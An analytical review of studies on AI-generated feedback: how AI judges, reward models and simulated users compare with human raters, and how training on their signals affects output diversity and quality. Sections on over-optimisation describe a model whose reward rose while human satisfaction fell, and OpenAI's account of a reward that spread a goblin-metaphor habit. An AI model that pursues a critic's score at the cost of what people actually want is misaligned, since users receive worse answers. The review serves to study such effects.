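Seven students from one university are a small sample of readers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a paper better known for showing how alike different models' answers are, had 25 people judge each item. The items came from 50 requests in Infinity-Chat, the paper's collection of 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. For each request, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers, which gave 31,250 labels. Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

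Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human score with three kinds of automatic score: the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers, the outputs of six reward models, and the ratings of four judges. All three tracked the human average less well on answers that people rated as about equally good and on answers where people disagreed most. The result held under several ways of choosing these answers.

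Part of that drop would occur with any rater. When answers have nearly equal average ratings, much of the difference between them depends on which 25 people happened to take part, so there is little real difference for any rater's scores to correlate with. Repeating the calculation with a twenty-sixth person's ratings would show how much of the drop is specific to critics. Without that baseline, the result does not show that critics handle contested answers worse than an individual person would.

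Jiang and colleagues observe that reward models give different scores to answers that people, on average, rate equally. Consistent gaps of this kind allow uniform feedback to narrow the range of a generator's outputs.

### Agreement with people and agreement among judges

Developers usually validate an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. A judge can pass this test and still give far more uniform verdicts than people do. Suppose 70% of people prefer the same answer on each item. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 70% of the time, even though it never expresses the minority's view.

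In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with individual business experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Their 47 experts wrote 413 questions about decisions that European executives face, and two experts graded each answer from six leading models. The experts ranked the answers, scored them on a five-part rubric, and marked them against a checklist written for that question. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which (if there are no ties) is the share of answer pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Between two experts, tau was 0.34 for the rankings, 0.35 for the rubric and 0.43 for the checklist. Between the AI judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and an expert, it was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.51. For the rankings, this means that two experts ordered about 67 of every 100 pairs alike,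 compared with about 74 for the judge and an expert.

Arnal and colleagues don't count the higher correlation in the judge's favour, calling it an artifact of the judge's wider spread of scores. Its average rubric scores ran from 2.72 for the weakest model to 4.54 for the strongest, while the experts' ran only from 3.04 to 4.14. The wider spread can't be the whole explanation, since tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching them doesn't change. A likelier reason is that the judge has less of the individual variation that separates one expert from another. The wider spread still matters for training, because it produces larger reward gaps between the same answers. It is uncertain how far this holds for other judges, as the researchers tested only one.

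Different AI judges disagree with one another. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Any two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time on average, close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's human raters, who rated different material. Labels from a varied set of judges are therefore much less uniform than those from a single judge whose labels never change.

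Cao and colleagues also had seven people rate 23 cases, on which they agreed 62.1% of the time. The researchers had picked 21 of those cases because models disagreed on them, so the figure is not comparable with the judges' 74.0%. On those 21, people agreed 57.6% of the time. The judges agreed 49.8% of the time on the 11,524 pairs that divided them most, but that figure is low because the pairs were selected for disagreement. The study does not show whether people or the judges vary more on ordinary material.

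The study by Cao and colleagues is more informative about why judges differ. Each judge also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and correctness. The researchers set aside two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses. Among the rest, even judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans because they gave different weight to the same differences: all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful.

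Cao and colleagues estimated those weights from each judge's choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same in separate halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the correlation between two judges' weights averaged 0.61. The judges also differed in their assessments of correctness, not just in their priorities. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which response had the more correct final answer.

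People may differ in a similar way. The seven raters agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons, far more than on the winners. Some of the short-story readers relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to nearly all the qualities. Using one judge therefore replaces a group's varied priorities with a single stable set.

### Written reviews

Some critics return comments instead of scores, and these comments can be repetitive too. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of reviews of 1,786 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, they embedded three reviews and subtracted their average similarity from 1, so identical reviews would score 0. Human reviews scored 0.43. The highest AI score, 0.31, came from the researchers' own system, in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper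 before one writes the review. Other multi-agent systems and general-purpose models scored between 0.20 and 0.26. Four models fine-tuned on past reviews scored only 0.01 or 0.02, so their three reviews of a paper were almost interchangeable.

The human reviews came from different people, whereas the AI reviews came from three runs of one system. This comparison suits a developer who plans to replace a panel with repeated calls to one critic, but it does not show how much three different AI reviewers would vary. The measure may also pick up differences in form, such as length, which had a standard deviation of 295 words for human reviews and 61 for ScholarPeer's. Variety in the comments does not guarantee variety in the verdicts, since three reviewers can raise different objections and all recommend rejection.

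Repetition across texts is a separate problem, because a generator trained on stock comments gets the same advice whatever it writes. Rashkin and colleagues gave eight now-old models about 1,300 short stories, three-quarters of which they had damaged by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the text back and forth. The models could reply that a text was perfect. GPT-3.5 did so in 43% of its comments, but only 29% of those comments were about undamaged stories, only slightly more than the 25% expected if it had praised stories at random. The models' comments also shared much of their wording, scoring from 0.38 to 0.77 on a measure of how many three-word sequences recur in comments on other texts, though there was no human figure for comparison.

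### Simulated users

An AI system can also give feedback by playing a user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 such simulators with people who had used ChatGPT for coding or writing. Each simulator received the goals of 5,000 real users per task and pursued them in conversation with an AI assistant. A language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how the user made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. A clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 types.

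The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when frequencies match, to compare how often each type occurred among real and simulated users. On coding, the simulators' divergence from real users ranged from 0.25 to 0.61, while two sets of real users differed by 0.03. On writing, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, compared with 0.02 between sets of real users. The simulators also resembled one another, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons, so replacing one simulator with another may change little.

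The divergence rises both when a simulator lacks a common human behaviour and when it adds a rare one, so it does not measure narrowness alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest match on coding, the two errors were about equally large. The model seldom produced the terse, businesslike commands that real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Part of the gap may also arise because the real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model.

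The extra thanks would matter if a developer treated them as approval. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 238,636 turns from real ChatGPT conversations. Users praised the assistant in 1.26% of them and criticised it in 14.15%, and the rest were neutral. Gemini also estimated each user's satisfaction from the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Simulators' own ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.37 to 0.49. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, which may partly reflect agreement with its own estimates. Since the users never gave these ratings, the correlations also can't show whether simulated satisfaction varies less than real satisfaction.

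### Proposed causes of homogeneous feedback

The simplest and best-supported cause is that developers call one model many times. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers with LLaMA and 92.3% with Qwen. The stable weights that Cao and colleagues measured also support this explanation.

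A shared rubric alone is a less convincing explanation. The short-story readers all used the same definitions of the five qualities and still disagreed almost as often as chance would predict. More specific criteria do seem to increase agreement between people. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts was 0.29 for the general rubric and 0.52 for the checklists, though the two instruments also measure different things. A rubric's weights may matter more than its wording. When a developer fixes how much each criterion counts, every judge using the rubric has the same priorities, and differences in priority account for part of the disagreement among judges and perhaps among people.

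Critics may also learn a consensus because their training data contain little disagreement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models and judges do worse on contested answers because they learned mainly from clear-cut examples. Many preference datasets also have only about three ratings per item, which hides much of people's disagreement. Developers can add to this by picking the judge closest to the average rating, as the short-story researchers did, because that method gives no credit for reflecting individual taste. This explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would train two critics on the same votes, one on the averages and one on the full spread, and compare their judgments of new items that divide people.

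The role of shared training text is even less certain. Jiang and colleagues list common data sources and contamination with AI-generated text among the possible reasons that models' answers look alike, but leave the question to future work. The short-story result is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the Llama judges date from before reasoning models became common and so probably didn't acquire their preference by training on such models' output. Later stages of training may contribute instead. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one writing task, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version behaved more like real users than the version with further training did.

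If errors are correlated across models, even a panel of different critics would correct only some of them. The figures in *JudgeProfile* allow a rough estimate of this correlation. On average, the 21 judges matched the datasets' reference labels 66.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges would both be right on 44% of pairs and both wrong on 11%, so they would agree on 55%. They actually agreed on 74.0%, which requires both to be wrong on about 21% of pairs. When one judge was wrong, a second was therefore also wrong about 61% of the time, compared with 34% under independence. The correlation between their errors is roughly 0.42. By the formula for averaging raters, even a very large panel would keep about 42% of a single judge's error variance.

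This estimate probably overstates the problem. Many of the reference labels record somebody's preference, so when two judges agree against a label, the label may be the unusual opinion. People also make shared errors on hard items, and only the same calculation for human raters on the same pairs could show whether critics share more errors. The two input figures also don't cover exactly the same pairs, since the accuracy comes from a held-out quarter of the data.

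Other evidence of agreement between models has the same ambiguity. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 26 chat models by how often they flattered users, claimed human feelings or broke similar rules. The ranking barely changed when a judge from OpenAI or Google replaced the Claude judge, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. All three judges may have been right, and averages over thousands of checks can hide disagreement about individual answers. Accuracy explains the short-story result less well, because Llama and Qwen judges shared a strong preference that the readers did not.

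### Tasks on which people agree

Human raters sometimes agree closely. In Tiwari's experiment, nine people scored the same 300 answers, and the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.967. The two AI judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Because the judges matched such a strong consensus so poorly, the danger here is over-optimisation towards answers that people dislike, more than the loss of a minority's taste. The experiment is weak evidence about current critics, however, because both judges were small and the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whose mistakes may have been obvious to people. A correlation of 0.967 is also remarkably high for nine people using a 100-point scale.

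On some tasks, an AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), people and a judge classified stories by genre, style and tone. The judge agreed with people 89.86% of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.63% of the time. Because people disagreed so little, replacing them with the judge loses hardly any variety. The largest gap between critics and people appeared on questions like whether one story is better than another, which is quite different from classifying a story as humorous.

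The most serious objection is that much human disagreement may be noise, which is one view of the 37% disagreement in Slocum and colleagues' data. However, the short-story readers had consistent leanings that random carelessness would not produce, which is some evidence of real taste. For six of the seven, overall choices closely followed at least one of the five qualities, and all seven agreed on three pairs where one story was clearly better. In 12 of 18 statistical models, differences between readers also explained more of the variation in votes than differences between pairs did.

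But the readers answered all six questions about a pair on the same page, so someone who chose a story on a whim could easily have matched the other answers to that choice. Even the average of seven readers was not very reliable. The researchers estimated that only about a third of its variation reflected real differences between the pairs. Showing the same readers the same pairs some weeks later would help to distinguish real preferences from noise, because a reader with a settled preference should mostly choose the same story again.

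## Training experiments with AI feedback

An AI critic whose verdicts vary less than people's may not narrow a generator's outputs in practice, because training may stop before the difference takes effect. Testing this requires training a generator and measuring how varied its outputs are. The experiments so far bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether outputs become less varied during training, and more so with AI labels than with human ones. The second is whether the critic's score keeps rising after human approval stops rising.

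### The same generator with AI and human labels

The cleanest test of the first question would be to train two copies of a generator on the same prompts, one with AI labels and one with human labels, and then compare the variety of their outputs. Lee and colleagues trained two such copies of PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, but did not compare the variety of their outputs. The human labels came from existing comparison datasets, and the much larger PaLM 2 L relabelled the same pairs.

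On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled copy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-labelled copy to the starting model 73% of the time. They split 50/50 when they compared the two copies directly. On helpful dialogue, they preferred the AI-labelled copy to the starting model 63% of the time and the human-labelled copy to the starting model 64% of the time, and they chose the AI-labelled copy over the human-labelled one in 52% of direct comparisons. For harmlessness, the evaluators judged each response by itself and rated 88% of the AI-labelled copy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled copy and 64% for the starting model.

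Ratings like these don't measure repetition across summaries, but Lee and colleagues also read and compared the summaries. The two copies' summaries were often similar, but several from the AI-labelled copy ended with "How do I get over this?", a question neither stated nor implied in the original posts. The human-labelled copy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age. Evaluators who ranked 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no statistically significant difference between the copies. The stock ending resembles the wedding parties on a small scale, but the evidence is a handful of summaries that the researchers noticed.

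None of the experiments described below directly measures whether AI feedback narrows a generator's output more than human feedback does, so that claim still rests on theory and indirect evidence.

Even with a diversity score, the cause of any difference would be somewhat uncertain, because the human and AI labels also differed in form. Each human label named a winner, while the AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Training on soft labels like these favours smaller reward gaps than training on bare choices, so the AI labels might have reduced the generator's diversity less. It is uncertain how soft they were in practice, because the best prompts for summaries and helpful dialogue had the labeller reason step by step first, which had made the labeller's probabilities extreme in Constitutional AI.

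The labeller's agreement with people is also less informative than it looks. PaLM 2 L matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73–77% at which people agree with one another on that dataset. But the researchers calculated the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. This excluded contested pairs, where a uniform critic should do the most damage.

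### Diversity under human labels

The measurement would be easy to make, because a protocol already exists. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the same Reddit posts and human comparisons, but only human labels. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA to imitate reference summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning with a beta of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they then sampled 16 summaries from the finished model and 16 from the model trained only to imitate.

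They measured variety in three ways: counting distinct word sequences while correcting for length, comparing the meaning of sentences using embeddings, and using a language-inference model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post on the first two measures, but made no meaningful difference on the third.

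Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by a much smaller amount. To test whether the reward model was responsible, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the imitation model and used the same reward model to keep the one with the highest reward. Measured by wording and embeddings, summaries of different posts varied at least as much as they did without this selection. The reward model alone therefore can't account for the loss of variety across posts, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

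These results are the main historical evidence that RLHF narrows outputs, and they held for a second family of models at several sizes. However, the experiment found narrowing only in summarisation. Models that followed general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues attribute this, perhaps rightly, to the greater length of RLHF answers and to their diversity measures, which were designed for short texts.

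When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, performance fell, as expected, but so did the variety of summaries of the same post. Under the formula for the optimum, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, so either training had stopped far from the optimum or the penalty affected the run in some way that the formula leaves out. Developers therefore can't assume that strengthening the penalty will restore diversity.

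### Losses at each stage of training

An AI assistant usually goes through several kinds of training, only some of which involve a critic. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of output diversity at each stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate models and the training data. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and compared the answers' embeddings.

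Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think line first trains the model to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then applies DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after its imitation stage, trains it to imitate a broader set of answers from several sources, and then applies the same two later stages. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

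| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of diversity came from training the model to imitate text written by other AI models, before a critic had scored any answers. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant could easily blame the critic for these losses. The number of sources seems to matter, since imitating the broader set of answers recovered about 40% of the diversity lost in training on the two-teacher data. Some of that recovery may have come from retraining the collapsed model rather than from the broader data.

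AI feedback is most visible in the Instruct line's DPO stage, where a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs. Diversity fell by 23 points at that stage, compared with 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the state of the model at that point. The Instruct model reached DPO with much more diversity left to lose, so the AI judge cannot be assumed to account for the whole difference. The Olmo lines differ in several ways at once, but an experiment that changed only the source of the preference labels could isolate the judge's effect.

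RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, as the theory suggests it would when every correct solution earns the same reward. But the RL-Zero models also learned less. They solved 50–61% of school maths problems in the test set on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation on correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On maths problems, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did.

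Stories have no correct answer, so no such correction is possible. The effective number of distinct stories among 16 outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Over the same period, the wording of the Think model's stories became more varied, with its score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but their embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

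### Labels that always favour one side

The experiments so far measured what a model writes when the prompt doesn't request a particular kind of answer. A narrow range of default answers would matter less if users could get other kinds by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users still can get them after training on labels that always favour the same side, the extreme case of a uniform critic.

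The experiments used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained a model towards one side of a value, then repeated this for the other side and for five more values. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with imitation and DPO, Llama 3.1 with imitation and RLHF, and Gemma 4 with imitation only. At intervals they asked the model held-out questions, both with no guidance and with an explicit instruction to answer from one side or the other.

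Models trained by imitation chose the favoured side on nearly all unguided questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift carried over to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words, although they had trained only on multiple choice. At the start, the models could take either side on request, but they then became steadily worse at taking the other side. By the end of Llama's imitation runs, it could follow instructions for both sides on almost none of the questions. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this loss worse.

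A model might fail such a request because it does not comply or because it can no longer recognise the requested option. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues gave the model a description of one side and asked only which option matched it. Recognition declined at nearly the same rate as the ability to follow the instruction, and most failures to comply came with a failure to recognise the option. A short round of further training on recognition questions raised both abilities from near zero to above 90% and mostly left the favoured default in place. Some of the recovery may reflect ordinary practice on a related task, because the recognition and instruction prompts have similar wording.

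The implication for AI feedback is conditional, because the researchers made up the labels without using a critic or human raters. Unanimous human labels would presumably have had the same effect. But if a critic's labels are nearly unanimous on some question of taste or value, a model trained on them can stop giving other answers even when users explicitly request them. This loss appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple choice. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too.

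### Experiments in which outputs did not narrow

Not every training run reduces diversity, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversity. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that using a single measure for all tasks is a mistake. They define functional diversity as differences that a user would find meaningful, and sort requests into eight kinds by what those differences would be.

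| Kind of request | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another method |
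| Factual enquiry | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another point of view |

They then asked 22 people whether the answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. AI judges whose instructions included the relevant row of the taxonomy had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority opinion, compared with 0.78 for embedding diversity and 0.63 for vocabulary.

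In an exploratory experiment, Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an automated reward model for 1,000 steps, using DPO in some runs and GRPO in others. GPT-4o used the taxonomy to count the functionally different answers. The count did not collapse, and in some runs it rose. The GRPO runs included a beta of 0.001, a value for which the theory predicts almost total collapse at the optimum.

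The change of measure probably does not fully explain why this result differs from the losses in Olmo 3. On creative writing, the largest category in one of the two training sets, embeddings matched human opinion about as well as GPT-4o did (0.79 and 0.74, on only 15 pairs). The starting point seems more important. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began, just as the Think model had little left for DPO to remove. It still had some variety to lose, though. Before the extra training, five attempts at a creative request produced about 2.2 functionally different answers, and five attempts at a request for advice produced about 1.8. A thousand steps may also stop far short of the optimum. The result is good evidence that a moderate amount of training against an automated critic need not narrow an assistant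 further, but weak evidence about the full course of training from base model to assistant.

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead of with their own earlier versions. They used the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide:

$$C(q) = \sum_a q(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

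where $q(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. If people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, so $R$ is 1.64. Values above 1 mean that the model is more uniform than people, and values below 1 mean that it is more varied. For computer programs, which almost never coincide exactly, the researchers replaced exact matches with a score for similar structure.

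On opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were more uniform than human programmers and the two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the extra variety may come from incorrect programs, since the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs can differ in more ways than right ones.

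Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the human answers. With enough data, all of them moved towards the human level from whichever side they had started. On the surveys, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 after roughly 3,000 examples. Small amounts of data could make matters worse: one Qwen model that had started near the human level rose to 2.22 on an American survey before it came back down. The researchers also prove that

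$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. A model that fits human answers closely enough must therefore have nearly human diversity.

The experiment helps to explain the Olmo results, although it involved no critic and so does not test AI feedback. Imitation moves a model towards the variety of its source, which is high for thousands of survey respondents and low for two AI teachers. Training on preferences does not reliably do this, because its target is the sharpened distribution that the theory describes, and fitting that target more closely can reduce variety.

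### Rising scores and falling approval

The second question concerns over-optimisation, in which the critic's score keeps climbing while people's approval levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew the best-known curves of this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the public. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and generators trained against the smaller ones. The large model's score for those generators followed a simple curve:

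$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The score rises at first, peaks, and then declines as the logarithmic term comes to dominate. Because a model stood in for people, the curves show how one reward model's scores diverge from another's, but can't show the effect of a bias that the small reward model and the stand-in share and people lack.

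In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese technology company Tencent used human evaluators to assess a model trained with AI feedback. They started from a version of Llama 2 13B with further training in Chinese and English. They had GPT-3.5 compare answers to 18,500 prompts, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and used it for reinforcement learning. About 20 evaluators then assessed the answers the model gave to 240 Chinese prompts at several points in training, without knowing which model had written them. They compared each answer with the starting model's and marked whether it was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

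| Model | Preference over starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| AI feedback, early | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| AI feedback, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| AI feedback, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Revised method, middle | 56.9% | 65.0% |

The reward rose throughout. Preference rose and then partly fell, as in the classic curve, but satisfaction never rose. If the team had collected only comparisons, the middle version would have looked like a clear success.

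Judging from the answers, the reason seems to be that evaluators mostly preferred the trained model when both answers were satisfactory and its own was fuller or better laid out. For example, when asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly gave $28.75, but the trained model won because it showed the working. Adding more detail made other answers worse. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model supplied it, while the trained model went on to recite more of the poem and add a commentary that contained mistakes.

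The drop in satisfaction is less certain than it appears in the table. By the middle of training, it was 11 answers out of 240. If the two sets of answers were independent, this difference would be about one standard error, though using the same prompts for both probably makes the comparison more precise. Automatic tests support the result, as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming fell from 47.3 to 39.4 over 360 steps.

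Li and colleagues traced the problem to GPT-3.5's labels. These matched the labels of human checkers on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions, the last of which is no better than chance. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detail and style whether or not the answer was right.

Their revised method judges maths and multiple-choice questions in steps. GPT-3.5 first extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with a known correct one. Any correct response beats any wrong one, and pairs of wrong responses produce no training signal. The AI's assessment of the reasoning is used only to choose between correct responses. Agreement with human checkers rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice, while the labelling cost rose by only about a tenth. For harmful requests, the team used an AI model to find prompts that the generator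 answered badly, had the generator rewrite those answers, and trained on the pairs.

With these labels, evaluators still preferred the trained model (56.9%), and satisfaction rose slightly, by five answers out of 240. The average test score held at 47.3 after 360 steps. Scores on a maths test rose somewhat during training with the original method but not with the revised one, despite its better maths labels. With longer training, test scores declined under both methods.

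The experiment had no human-labelled version, so it cannot show whether this failure is peculiar to AI feedback. The evaluators preferred the middle model's answers while finding fewer of them satisfactory, so a reward model trained on their comparisons might have learned some of the same preference for detail. The researchers did not measure diversity, so it is unclear whether the fuller style also made the answers more alike. GPT-3.5 is a weak critic by current standards, and a better one would make fewer mistakes about correctness. However, the researchers expected even GPT-4 to solve the problem only partly, because no critic then available could check every detail of a response.

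The comparison by Lee and colleagues is evidence that such failures are avoidable. In one version, PaLM 2 XS was both the labeller and the generator, and its labels agreed with confident human raters on only 62.7% of summary pairs. Evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, not reliably less than the 71% achieved with the large labeller. In the Tencent experiment, labels of roughly similar overall accuracy (59%) did harm. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that the Tencent labels consistently favoured detail over correctness, a bias that does not average out in a reward model as scattered errors tend to.

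Using the judge's scores directly as the reward worked even better, perhaps because a judge, unlike a reward model, does not depend on a sample of the starting generator's answers. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the directly trained summaries to those trained through a reward model 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting generator were the same model, and the trained version still beat the starting one in 66% of comparisons.

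A critic no more capable than the generator can therefore still improve it by people's standards. But for summaries and helpful dialogue, the evaluators only ranked answers against one another, and they assessed finished models instead of tracking approval during training. The middle version of the Tencent model would also have passed this kind of evaluation.

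## Observations of released models

Most of the training experiments used small or older models, so their results may not apply to the assistants people use every day. Observing released models avoids that problem, but the causes of their behaviour are hard to identify, because companies rarely publish the rewards and data they used, and outsiders can't retrain a model with one part of the training changed. OpenAI could inspect its own training when its models developed an odd habit, and it traced much of the habit to a single reward.

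### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's account of why its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include these creatures. The word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. A word can still be rare after such an increase, and the company was not especially alarmed.

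The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned the creatures and found that most used "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Its instructions were to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without it.

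The instructions call for playful language, which explains part of that difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

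Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both creature words and high scores, but it does not show that the word itself raised the reward. Playful answers may be more likely to contain a goblin, and the reward may have been for the playfulness. OpenAI describes the cause both ways, first as an unintended high reward for creature metaphors and later as a reward for a playful style that sometimes included goblins. Replacing each goblin with a different joke and rescoring the answers would distinguish the two explanations. The difference may hardly matter during training, because the algorithm makes a high-scoring answer more probable as a whole, including any words that did not contribute to the score.

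The habit then reinforced itself. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so reinforcement learning made creatures more common in the outputs the model generated during training. OpenAI used some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This made the model even more likely to mention goblins, and any later training started from a model that already had the habit.

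The habit also spread to answers that the reward had never scored. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, from a much lower starting point. The formula for the optimum does not predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts should leave the best answers to other prompts unchanged. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to others.

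GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit of mentioning these creatures could persist without the Nerdy personality. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

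OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblin mentions at once, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users bring the goblin mentions back.

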